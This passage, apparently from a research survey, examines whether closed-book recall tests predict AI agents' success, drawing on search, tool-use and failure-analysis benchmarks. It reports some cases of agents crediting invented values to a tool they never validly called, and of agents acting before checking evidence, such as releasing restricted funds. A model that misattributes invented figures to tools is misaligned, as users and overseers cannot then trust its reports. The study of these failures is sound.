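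Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately found a similar gap between closed-book and search scores in *EvoBrowseComp*. They used AI agents to write 800 questions whose answers depend on information from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.2% of them with tools and 9.0% without.

### A search agent with low closed-book scores

*REDSearcher* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained specifically for search. Several of its creators also worked on *LiveBrowseComp*, so the two papers aren't independent. The REDSearcher team generated training questions and discarded any that a model could answer without tools. They also rewrote clues so that the agent had to use a tool, for example by replacing a city's name with its driving time from another place.

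Without tools, REDSearcher scored lowest of the systems compared. With tools, it scored 80.1% on GAIA, above the 76.7% scored by GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. On BrowseComp, it scored 42.1%, or 57.4% when the harness cleared its history each time the context filled up, while GPT-5 scored 54.9%. Screening the systems by their closed-book answers to these questions would have rejected REDSearcher first.

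The creators take the low closed-book score as a sign that the model relies less on memorized facts, but a model this small would probably have recalled less than its larger competitors regardless. Either way, the result counts against the floor claim, at least for this kind of closed-book test.

A small model with tools can also outscore a larger model without them. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Qwen3-8B scored 4.8% on GAIA without tools and 15.2% with them. Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters, scored 9.1% without tools. But tools lowered the smaller model's score on GPQA's science questions from 44.9% to 39.9%. The paper attributes this drop to search results overriding correct stored knowledge.

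### When a stored value contradicts the tool

The reverse can also happen, when a model reports a memorized value even though the tool has returned a different one. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests for this with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a simulated tool, which returns a value that differs from the one a model is likely to have memorized. For instance, a model asked for a share price has to report the tool's figure rather than one it saw in training. The other 250 tasks need no tool, so the model should answer directly.

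The best of 19 models, Grok 4.3, called the tool and used its result properly on 86.3% of the tasks that needed one. Models failed much more often by skipping the tool (19% of these tasks for the median model) than by calling it and ignoring the result (about 3%). Two further models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no valid calls, but in several answers they gave plausible-looking values and credited them to a tool.

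Stored knowledge probably causes some of these errors. In finance, the median model ignored about 12% of tool results, compared with under 1% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that familiar figures such as share prices compete with the tool's output. However, the benchmark can't show whether a wrong value came from memory or was invented.

Larger models ignored fewer tool results than smaller ones. The rate fell from 30.4% for Llama 3.1 8B to 11.2% for the 70B version, and from 5.1% for Qwen2.5 7B to 2.0% for the 72B version. If stored facts were the main reason models ignore results, the rate should have risen with size, because larger models store more facts. However, larger models may also be better at following the tool's output, and this could outweigh any greater tendency to rely on memory.

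On tasks that needed no tool, how often a model called one anyway depended more on its family than its size. Llama 3.1 70B called a tool on 77.7% of these tasks, while Qwen2.5 72B never did. A recall test can't detect this tendency because it never offers the model a tool.

Soni's tools return a short record containing the needed value, whereas a search agent has to notice the relevant passage among many long pages. This difference may explain why models rarely ignored results from Soni's tools, while agents in *LiveBrowseComp* used fewer than a third of the supporting documents they found.

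### Knowing when to search

A search engine can supply a missing fact only if the model decides to use it. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this decision in seven models. In one task, the models described 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs, and another language model checked their claims. Each model did the task without search, with compulsory search, and with the choice of whether to search.

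| Model | No search | Compulsory search | Free choice | How often it chose to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% |

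When the models had to search, their closed-book scores predicted their order with a rank correlation of 0.90. Some of that correlation is inflated because an answer written after a search can still contain stored facts. When the models could choose whether to search, the correlation fell to about 0.50. Mistral accounts for much of the drop. It tied for second place without search, but it never chose to search and so gained nothing from the tool.

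Searching also made some answers worse. Wu and colleagues counted a question as needing search if the model's unaided answer scored below 0.9 for factual accuracy. For gpt-oss-120b, 350 of the 500 questions met this definition. Forcing the model to search improved 44% of its answers to those questions, but worsened 32% of its answers to the other 150. The model scored 0.72 when it chose when to search, and would have scored 0.81 if it had always chosen correctly.

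The team also tested the models with a calculator. Llama 3.2 3B used it on 97% of a set of difficult word problems and solved only 2%. When the team limited calculator use to 20% of the problems, the model solved 14%. The model often misused the calculator, and storing more facts wouldn't obviously have fixed that.

#### Does an agent need to know its own limits?

*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained without a search engine and one that another team had trained with one. The version trained without search answered 27.6% of questions correctly, and the version trained with search answered 39.4%. The version with search looked up every question, including more than a quarter that it could have answered from memory.

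Lin and colleagues used an F-score to grade the model's decisions about whether to search. Precision is the share of the model's decisions to skip search that were right, and recall (in the statistical sense) is how often it skipped search when it could answer from memory. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, so an agent that always searches gets zero.

They then trained two 3-billion-parameter models in two stages, first to answer questions with and without search, and then to judge whether they needed to search.

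| Model and training | Correct answers | Search-decision score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary search training | 38.1% | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, AdaSearch | 36.0% | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary search training | 40.7% | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AdaSearch | 39.0% | 60.6 |

AdaSearch training reduced the number of searches by 34–38% but slightly lowered accuracy. Even after this training, the Qwen model was right only 45% of the time when it decided it could skip search. An agent that ignored its own knowledge and always searched did best on these questions, so judging when to rely on memory mainly saved money and time.

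In the same experiment, search narrowed the difference in recall between the two models. When Lin and colleagues trained them without search, Llama answered 29.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen 23.1%. With ordinary search training, the gap fell from 6.5 points to 2.6.

#### Abstention as a predictor

Abstaining on a recall test seems close to the skill an agent needs to decide when to search, because a model that answers "I don't know" has at least detected a gap in its knowledge. Abstention should therefore predict sensible searching better than accuracy does, as long as the model abstains on questions it would otherwise get wrong. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero without distinguishing what it could answer from what it couldn't.

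Wu and colleagues asked models, without giving them a tool, whether they knew the answer to a question or needed help. The replies were a poor indicator of whether the models actually needed help, and they predicted the later decision to search in some models but not others. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help.

By contrast, gpt-oss-120b's decisions to search largely matched whether it said it needed to. But on SimpleQA it guessed on almost every question it couldn't answer. A gate based on abstention would have classified it as unable to recognize gaps in its knowledge, although it could partly do so when asked directly.

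A model's internal activity may also contain better information about its limits than its answers do. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from this activity whether a model needed help. For most of the open models, the classifiers were more accurate than the model's own replies. An abstention score depends on how the developer trained the model to express doubt and on whether the model can detect its own ignorance.

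Neither Wu and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues compared abstention with accuracy as a predictor. Given their results, abstention is probably worth recording for an agent that decides for itself when to search, but it matters much less if the harness makes the agent search every time.

### Choosing tools without knowing much about them

*ToolSense* (Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had memorized a catalogue of about 47,000 tools, far too many to describe in a prompt. Each tool gets its own new symbol in the model's vocabulary. During training, the model first learns to connect each tool's description with its symbol, then learns to connect users' requests with the symbols of suitable tools.

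After both stages, the models' top 50 candidates included a suitable tool for 90–96% of requests in the main standard set, which spell out in detail what the user wants. For shorter, vaguer requests like those real users write, this fell to 27–44%. An ordinary search over the tool descriptions, using an OpenAI model that compares texts by meaning, reached 55.6%.

Hathidara and colleagues also asked factual questions about the tools, such as whether a tool handles a certain type of input. Some models with excellent scores on the standard requests did only about as well as guessing on these questions. The second stage of training had erased most of what the models learned about the tools in the first.

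This is a direct but narrow test of a causal claim, because the team measured the same model's choice of tools as it lost facts. If choosing a tool depended on those facts, the choices should have become worse. Instead, they improved on the realistic requests in seven of the eight versions the team trained.

The low scores on realistic requests are still consistent with a weaker claim, that a model may match familiar wording to a tool without understanding the tool, and then fail when a user phrases the request differently. *TRACE* (2026), a follow-up, trains models to keep their knowledge of the tools on the grounds that later training relies on it. Both papers concern facts about tools, so neither shows what would happen if a model lost its general knowledge.

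### Catching a damaged model

An evaluator might also use a recall test to check whether further training or compression has damaged a model. Compression makes a model cheaper to run by storing its parameters less precisely or removing some of them. The evaluator would compare the model with its earlier version, so differences in size and training between developers' models wouldn't distort the result.

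Evidence suggests such a check could wrongly pass some models and wrongly reject others. A test of facts about tools would have detected the loss that Hathidara and colleagues found, but would have rejected models that had become better at choosing tools. Merullo and colleagues' edit to model weights, described earlier, also damaged recall but left the model able to find facts in a text.

Two of Soni's failed runs show the opposite risk. In one, a formatting mismatch made the model produce garbled text, which a recall test in the same software would have caught immediately. In the other, mistral-7b made no valid tool calls, possibly because the software failed to read the calls it wrote. The model could still have passed a recall test, since such a test involves no tool calls.

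The most direct experiment would compress one model by increasing amounts and measure closed-book recall and function calling at each step. If recall always fell before function calling or at the same time, the recall test would be a reliable warning, though it might raise some false alarms. If function calling failed first, perhaps because one wrong bracket makes a call useless, the recall test would pass models that could no longer call functions properly. An evaluator can avoid the question by testing function calls directly, since single calls, like recall questions, are short and easy to score. Artificial Analysis already does this in its checks on hosting companies.

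## What agents' failure records show

If agents fail because they lack facts, records of their failed runs should show many facts that the model didn't know or misremembered. A record lists what the model wrote, the tool calls it made and the results it got back, so a reader can often find the step where the run went wrong. Studies of these records mostly find skipped lookups, misread results and bad reasoning from correct information. They rarely attribute a failure to a missing or misremembered fact that a recall test could have covered, but most of them could not easily have detected one.

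### How researchers sort failed runs

Some researchers read the records themselves. Others write rules that a program can check, such as whether the agent looked up an order before changing it. Many give the record and a list of categories to a second language model. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) requires the judging model to cite a log entry for every claim and to separate confirmed errors from causes it has only inferred.

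A single run can go wrong in several ways, so the labelling rule affects the results. *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives each failed run one label, for the earliest dominant cause that stopped the agent from finishing. *UniACE* (2026) allows several labels per run, so its percentages are shares of labels rather than of runs.

To check whether labels are reliable, researchers usually compare two or more labellers and correct for lucky agreement:

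kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), three experts graded agents' accounting work against 1,687 criteria and agreed 92.8% of the time. The work met about half of the criteria, so chance agreement was about 50%, and kappa was (0.928 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.86. This is strong agreement about whether the work was right, not about why the agents failed.

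A high kappa can also come from comparing a judging model with itself. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, report a kappa of 0.928 between repeated runs of the same judging model. A model that made the same mistakes in every run would score just as high. The team also checked samples of the labels by hand and refined the definitions until they found no systematic disagreement.

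### Guessing instead of checking

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) relies on a manual reading of 900 runs, in which three models attempted each of ten tasks 30 times. The tasks involved creating files, extracting lines of text, analysing spreadsheets and querying databases. The models were Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, all from 2025 and run without a reasoning mode. Roig first tried using language models as judges but gave up because their findings didn't always hold up when checked, even though they described plausible patterns and cited specific runs.

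Four types of failure kept recurring:

| Failure | Example | Could a recall test foresee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting before checking | Querying a table named "orders" when its real name is "enterprise_orders" | Perhaps the habit of guessing, but not the missing name |
| Replacing missing items | Using data from a similarly named company when the requested one isn't in the database | Perhaps the habit of guessing |
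| Distraction by irrelevant data | Multiplying order amounts by a price when the amounts are already revenue | No |
| Breakdowns during execution | Repeating a malformed tool call until the run ends | No |

No model could have memorized the correct table name, because the database was made up for the test. Inventing a name resembles a recall failure more than the other failures do, but a recall test could at most have revealed the habit of guessing, through a high hallucination rate.

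The remedy also suggests that the problem was a habit, since the models already had tools that could find the missing information. Granite completed 13 of 30 runs on one database task, but all 30 when the instructions told it to begin by inspecting the database's structure. On a harder task, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 53% to 88% when the instructions told it to inspect the structure and to answer zero for companies that weren't in the database.

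Roig gives counts for individual tasks but no overall shares for the four types. Granite failed 87 of its 90 spreadsheet runs, mostly because it read the files and estimated the totals itself instead of running code. All ten of DeepSeek's failures on one database task came from the unnecessary multiplication by price. Neither error was a failure to recall a fact.

DeepSeek V3.1 scored 92.2% on the full benchmark, compared with 59.4% for the original V3. The two models have the same architecture and size, so a larger capacity to store facts can't explain the improvement. Roig credits V3.1's extra training, and especially its ability to recover from errors.

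### Skipped lookups

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 285 tasks based on written manuals, such as an airline's rules or a company's purchasing procedure. The agent receives the manual and a set of tools. A program then checks the agent's tool calls against rules for that task, which specify required calls, forbidden calls and any required order. Six models each attempted every task five times and failed 10,895 checks in total.

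| Reason for the failed check | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call | 58% |
| The agent never made a call that an ordering rule depends on | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 2% |
| The agent took none of several permitted options | 1% |

The first two rows cover 8,355 failed checks, or about 77% of the total. The calls that agents skipped most often were mostly lookups, such as getting an item's details (615 failures) or checking the inventory (449). Many forbidden calls also resulted from skipping a lookup, as when an agent ordered new hardware without checking whether it was in stock. A recall test involves no tools, so it couldn't have predicted these omissions.

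These are counts of checks, and one bad run can fail several. In one retail task, a customer wanted to swap an item on an order that could no longer be changed. Qwen3.6 made six lookups, changed nothing and passed all five times. Two smaller models failed all five times because they looked up the order and immediately tried to modify it. Each of those runs failed the checks for the item lookups it skipped and the check against modifying the order.

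The results for gpt-oss-20b, which recalls very little, also fit poorly with the causal claim. It passed 41.8% of its attempts at the retail tasks, compared with 35.4% for GPT-5.4-mini and 29.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, although the margins of error are about 11 points. Its clearest weakness, which a recall test wouldn't have predicted either, was that 7.6% of its attempts across all domains crashed without leaving a usable record, the highest rate of the six models.

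The first row of the table could still include some factual errors, because a required call counts as missing if the agent makes it with the wrong details. For example, if an agent misremembered an airport code and used it to book a flight, the program would report a missing call. Anand and colleagues don't report how often the details were wrong.

Newer models also act too early. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in two harnesses each. Some tasks required a single action, such as a refund. When agents acted on these tasks, they did so before gathering the required evidence 37% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and harness. When they gathered the evidence first, they took the right action at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten model-harness combinations.

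A short test missed this weakness even though it covered the same decisions. The team showed three of the agents a proposed action for each single-action case and asked whether it should go ahead. The agents judged at least 95% of the cases correctly, but completed at most 52% of them when they had to investigate and act on their own. If questions about the task itself can miss premature action, questions about unrelated facts are unlikely to detect it any better.

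### Missing facts that no model could have stored

Trinh and colleagues show that an agent can fail because it lacks facts that recall tests don't cover. They put three to five gaps in each of 300 coding and database tasks by removing information or making the request ambiguous or contradictory. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told what "quick" means. The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who answers only if the question targets one of the gaps.

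With all the information supplied, four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for missing information, they solved 5% to 39%. So the missing information caused most of the failures. But the researchers left information out only if an agent couldn't find or guess it, so better recall couldn't have supplied it.

Their judging model sorted more than 3,600 failures into three areas: tool use, logic and alignment, which here means pursuing the wrong goal or making things up. The published shares are within each area, so they don't show what proportion of all failures each type caused. For logic failures on the database tasks, when agents had no way to ask for help, the shares due to "wrong beliefs" were:

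| Model | Logic failures due to wrong beliefs | Logic failures classified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 88.5% | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 75.8% | 99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.4% | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 97 |

The category includes misunderstandings of the database language and faulty calculations as well as wrong facts, so these figures support the causal claim less than they appear to. Other failures had little to do with knowledge. In 33 of its 40 tool-use failures, Claude explored the database at length but never made the critical call. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column named `economic_resilience` even though the documentation stated that it didn't exist.

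General knowledge probably mattered for some of the contradictions, which make up 22% of the gaps. One request describes hydrocarbons that contain metals, and an agent can spot the problem only if it knows that hydrocarbons consist of carbon and hydrogen. Another asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south. A recall test with easy questions might identify models that would miss such contradictions. The paper doesn't report how many contradictions depend on outside knowledge.

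### Invented facts and faulty reasoning

*AgentRx* (2026) provides the most useful breakdown for testing the causal claim. It sorted 170 failed runs from four domains by root cause. "Invention of information" accounted for 2.6% to 17.8% of failures, depending on the domain. Converting the percentages back into runs gives about 17 of the 170, or 10%. Agents misinterpreted a tool's output in about 52 runs (31%) and departed from their instructions or plan in about 41 (24%).

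The 10% is only a rough guide to how many failures a recall test could have predicted. An agent that invents a customer's account number has made up information, but no recall test covers that number. Conversely, agents may have misread some outputs because they lacked background knowledge, such as the meaning of a technical term.

*APEX-Accounting* tests agents on 160 tasks involving the accounts of ten invented companies, and the agent has to find the relevant files itself. Two of its 39 failure categories are for agents that rely on stored knowledge, either without ever searching the files or instead of using a tool. Benchek and colleagues had a judging model classify 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models, and none fell into either category. With a sample this size, the true share of such failures among these models' low-scoring runs could still be as high as about 4%.

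Faulty reasoning accounted for 53 of the 74 failures, or 72%. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a program director's report as a donor's written authorization and released $15,000 of restricted money. Agents failed to gather the right information in another ten runs.

But an agent can use its tools and still rely on faulty stored knowledge. The tasks require professional knowledge because they leave out methods that a competent accountant would know. An agent that misremembered an accounting rule would probably be classed as reasoning badly, because the list has no category for lacking a fact. The authorization error could be an example. A recall test about accounting might have predicted some of these failures, though a general one like SimpleQA probably wouldn't have.

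### What the labels can hide

Labels can also record a later symptom instead of the cause. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) notes that one failed step can cause others before anyone sees a problem. For example, an agent might misremember the year of a merger, search the wrong year's filings, find nothing and repeat the search until it reaches its step limit. A program that labels runs by how they ended would report that the agent ran out of steps. A judge looking for the earliest cause might report a failed search. The judge would find the factual error only if it noticed that the year was wrong, and a judge that relied on its own stored knowledge could make the same mistake.

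The *APEX-Accounting* failures come from three of the strongest models available, which a factual-recall test would be unlikely to screen out. Weaker models might fail much more often because they lack basic facts. *MANTRA* includes two models with about 8 billion parameters, but its manuals and databases supply nearly everything the agent needs, so it would reveal few missing facts even if a model had stored very little.

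Most of these studies use invented companies and databases, so models can't have memorized the answers. Their records are good evidence that agents often fail even when the facts are available to them, but much weaker evidence about research on the open web, where agents have to use stored knowledge to guide their search.

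## Small tests built to predict agentic scores

If agents mostly fail by skipping lookups or reasoning badly from correct information, a small test of planning or instruction-following might predict their failures better than a recall test. A recall screen therefore has to outperform other small tests as well as no screening. Researchers have built several such tests since 2025. Some researchers turn agents' past work into short questions, some search existing benchmarks for questions that predict agentic scores, and some run fewer agentic tasks.

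### Questions cut from agents' own runs

*APTBench* tests base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to follow instructions. Developers can't run a base model as an agent, but they want to know early whether it will become a good one.

The team collected runs in which an agent or a person had completed a task, and turned them into questions. In one run, an agent must find which agrarian university the winner of Abkhazia's 2025 presidential election attended. Its first search shows that the winner was Badra Gunba. In a question based on a step like this, the model sees the task and the run so far, and chooses the next step from six options. The right choice here is to search for Gunba's education. A language model wrote the five wrong options by adding mistakes to the right one, such as ending the task too soon or opening an irrelevant page. Other questions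 ask for the next command in a software task, or for the piece of code that contains a bug. There are 3,727 questions about software and 2,255 about research.

The team also checked whether ordinary benchmarks could predict agentic scores. They compared base models' published scores on tests of knowledge, maths and short programming exercises with the same models' agentic scores after further training. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 30 points. The correlations between five general benchmarks and four agentic ones were mostly weak, and more than half were negative.

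This is only limited evidence against a recall gate. MMLU is the closest thing to a recall test in the comparison, but the comparison has at most 12 models, nearly all of them strong. The general factor, which links MMLU-Pro closely to agentic benchmarks, came from 156 models of very different ability, so the two results may not conflict. When six models score within two points of each other on MMLU, the test can't rank them reliably, but it might still separate all six from a model that scores 50.

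Comparing base models with their later versions also weakens the correlation, because two developers can start from equally knowledgeable base models and then give them very different amounts of agentic training. A gate would test the finished model, which would remove some of this mismatch.

APTBench's questions had a much stronger, positive correlation with SWE-bench Verified, but the two comparisons don't use the same models. Only six of the 12 models in the comparison with general benchmarks are among the 14 base models tested on APTBench. The other six include Qwen3-235B, which had the highest MMLU score but did worse on Terminal-Bench than many models with lower MMLU scores. A fair comparison would use the same models for MMLU and APTBench, and it might have shown a smaller difference.

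The software questions also share material with SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark they are used to predict. In some, the model must pick the real fix for a bug from SWE-bench Lite, which comes from the same collection of problems. A model that memorized those fixes in training could do well on both, which would make the small test look more predictive than it is.

The correlation became even stronger when the team left out the questions with very long texts. GLM-4.5's scores show why. It scored zero on writing the next command in a bug-fixing run, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%. GLM-4.5 averaged 40.3% on all the software questions, less than Qwen3 8B. Without the two long tasks, its average rises to 48.1%, well ahead of Qwen3 8B, which fits its high score on SWE-bench Verified much better. There may be a good technical reason to drop those questions, but the team chose to drop them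 after seeing the results.

#### A jump between two small models

The most useful result for the floor claim is a sudden improvement among small models.

| Base model | Software questions | Research questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.3% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 38.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.6% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 41.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 25.1% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 24.3% | 27.2% |

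Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters adds 14 points on the software questions, and doubling the size again adds only 3. *APTBench* concludes that models below some critical size don't acquire agentic abilities. If that's right, an evaluator could safely reject models below that size without running them as agents.

The jump is mostly in planning. Qwen3 1.7B chose the right plan for setting up a piece of software 35% of the time, and the 4-billion-parameter version did so 72% of the time. Size made little difference on some other questions. When the models had to write the answer to an English research question from a completed search, the smaller one scored 30.7% and the larger one 30.2%. Part of the jump may also come from the smaller model being unable to handle long multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 1.7B and SmolLM3 3B both answered 25 of the 147 questions about setup errors correctly,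 which could happen if both kept choosing the same letter.

A recall test probably wouldn't detect this floor. The formula that Smith and colleagues fitted for recall of scholarly references has no jump at this size. For a topic with 10,000 works, it gives a score of 0.05 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.08 for one with 4 billion, so a cut-off separating the two would have to fall within that very narrow range.

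Differences between model families make screening by recall harder. Llama models tend to recall more than Qwen models of the same size, so Llama 3.2 3B could easily recall more than Qwen3 4B, yet it scores 16 points lower on APTBench's software questions. A minimum recall score could therefore reject Qwen3 4B and pass Llama 3.2 3B. *APTBench* attributes differences between models of similar size mainly to whether their training data suited agentic work, which a recall test doesn't measure.

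### Searching for questions that predict

PACE, a method developed by Song and colleagues, searches existing benchmarks for questions whose results correlate with agentic scores. The team used 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, and 19 cheap benchmarks to predict scores on four agentic ones: GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal (software problems that include images) and SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose a bug). All the agentic scores came from one harness, OpenHands, so differences between harnesses don't distort them.

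For each agentic benchmark, the method works as follows.

1. Set one model aside.
2. For every cheap question, calculate the rank correlation between the other 13 models' results on it and their agentic scores. Ignore the sign, so that a question that better agents tend to get wrong also counts as useful.
3. Calculate how much each question contributes to the main differences between models across the whole pool. This step uses a close relative of principal component analysis.
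4. Choose 100 questions. Some have the highest correlations, and the others have the highest product of the results of steps 2 and 3.
5. Fit one regression to each of the two groups of questions, and blend their predictions of the agentic score.
6. Predict the score of the model set aside and compare it with the real one.
7. Repeat all of this until every model has been the one left out.

The regressions also allow for noise in the agentic scores. An agentic benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, and a different set would have changed a model's score a little. Song and colleagues therefore resampled the tasks at random many times and fitted the regressions to all the resulting scores. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the rank correlation between predicted and real scores from 0.39 to 0.67.

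| Agentic benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

A very small test can apparently predict agentic scores almost as well as a much larger one. Increasing the number of questions from 25 to 400 reduced the average error only from 4.0 to 3.3 points and raised the rank correlation from 0.83 to 0.87. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 14 models.

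Based on the costs that Song and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 4.5, running all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified costs about $595, while the 100 questions that PACE selected to predict the result cost about $1. They suggest using the method to screen models, so that only those likely to be competitive go on to the full evaluation. Screening with a factual-recall test is the same proposal with different questions.

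#### Does it beat guessing the average?

An average error of 2.09 points on SWE-bench Verified means little if all 14 models have similar scores, because predicting the average score for every model, without running any test, might be almost as accurate.

The paper doesn't directly compare PACE with guessing the average score, but one of its baselines comes close to such a guess. That baseline is Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, so it chooses the questions and fits the weights in one step. With the heaviest penalty the team tried, Lasso's rank correlation was 0.00, so it had almost certainly dropped every question and was predicting the average. Its error across the four benchmarks was then 7.5 points, about twice PACE's 3.8.

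PACE's advantage over guessing the average may be much smaller on SWE-bench Verified. For single benchmarks, the paper reports Lasso's error only at the best penalty, and on SWE-bench Verified that error was 2.82 points. Lasso with the heaviest penalty just guesses the average, and it can't do better than Lasso with the best penalty, so guessing the average must be off by at least 2.82 points. PACE's error of 2.09 points is lower, but perhaps by less than a point. PACE also puts about one in five pairs of models in the wrong order.

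The low error reflects how similar these models are. All 14 came from leading developers between 2025 and early 2026, and none is weak enough that a screening test should reject it. The results show that PACE can roughly rank good agents, but Song and colleagues didn't test whether it can identify bad ones.

#### What PACE selects

The chosen questions barely resemble a recall test. Each row of the table describes the 100 questions chosen for one agentic benchmark. The paper reports how many of these questions cover each ability, and those counts limit how many can come from MMLU or GPQA.

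| Agentic benchmark | Planning (PlanBench) | Visual questions | MMLU or GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 37 | 20 | At most 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 65 | At most 7 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 22 | 25 | At most 2 |
| SWT-Bench | 56 | 44 | None |

GAIA's set also includes 26 questions from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

MMLU and GPQA supply about half of the questions listed for the pool, but at most 12 of the 400 questions the search selected test knowledge in the style of those benchmarks. This is evidence against using multiple-choice knowledge tests to compare strong agents.

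The PACE result is weaker evidence about open recall, because the pool has no test like SimpleQA. Leading models now get most MMLU questions right, and a question that every model answers correctly can't predict anything. Questions about obscure facts still separate these models well. In DeepSeek's figures from spring 2026, scores on SimpleQA Verified ran from 34% to 76%. If that test had been in the pool, the search might have chosen many of its questions. Adding them and running PACE again would take little work and would directly test whether recall predicts anything that planning and instruction-following don't.

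The questions chosen to predict SWE-bench Verified scores are the strangest, because 65 of the 100 involve images, such as visual puzzles and screenshots of web pages, while the benchmark's own tasks contain only text and code. SWE-bench Multimodal does contain images, but the set chosen for it has only 25 image questions. Song and colleagues explain that leading models differ most on visual questions, while most of the models can already do the programming exercises.

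Questions with images could also predict agentic scores by identifying who made the model. Several of the 14 models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, work only with text. If they scored near zero on these questions, the results would partly measure whether a model accepts images at all. In this group, the models that do are mostly closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The prediction would become less reliable if a developer added image input to a weak agent or released a strong one without it.

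Recall has the same weakness when it works as a stand-in for model size.

#### Why a perfect fit means little

Chance could also explain some of the odd choices. Suppose a random six of the 13 models answer a question correctly. There are 1,716 possible groups of six, including one made up of the six best agents and one of the six worst. In either case, the question appears to separate good agents from bad ones perfectly, since PACE ignores the sign. If all 44,238 questions in the team's analysis were random in this way, about 50 would appear to separate the agents perfectly, enough to fill half of the test.

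Real questions aren't random, but the example shows the risk of selecting questions from a huge pool using only a few models. The regression adds a second problem because, with 100 questions and 13 models, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce all 13 scores exactly, and most would be useless for predicting a 14th model's score. The results on SWE-bench Verified show how far the fit to known models can differ from the accuracy on new ones.

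| Method | Error, fitted models | Error, left-out models | Rank correlation, fitted models | Rank correlation, left-out models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.00 | 2.82 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Ridge | 0.19 | 2.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| PACE | 1.34 | 2.09 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Lasso reproduces the scores of the models it was fitted to without any error, but it can barely rank new ones. An evaluator who checked only the fitted models would think it the best of the three methods. PACE fits those models less closely but predicts new ones better, probably because it evaluates each question separately instead of fitting all of them at once. PACE also has a smaller error than Ridge, a regression that shrinks the weights without setting them to zero, but its lead in ranking is negligible here.

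A recall gate built from the SimpleQA questions that best match last year's agentic scores will have the same problem. With thousands of questions and a dozen or so models, some questions will match by luck. A random sample of recall questions avoids this because it isn't chosen to fit any scores.

Choosing questions more carefully doesn't always help. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) compared ways of shrinking a benchmark to a small subset. On TruthfulQA, a random subset gave an average error of 3.9 points across several subset sizes. One method that selects questions by fitting a linear model gave 18.7, and the best method gave 2.9. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) improved both the regression and the choice of questions. This made their predictions consistently better than those of earlier methods, except when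 they had data on very few models, and fourteen is very few.

### Models better than any seen before

Leaving out one model at a time is a fair test only if future models resemble the ones in the study. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, examined what happens when new models differ. They tried 11 ways of estimating a model's full score on each of 19 benchmarks from at most 50 of that benchmark's questions. Each benchmark had results for at least 84 models.

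The first experiment fitted each method on a random three-quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. The second fitted each method on the weaker half and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The second is closer to real use, since evaluators mostly want to test new models that may be better than the old ones.

| Method, with 50 questions | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models |
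|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
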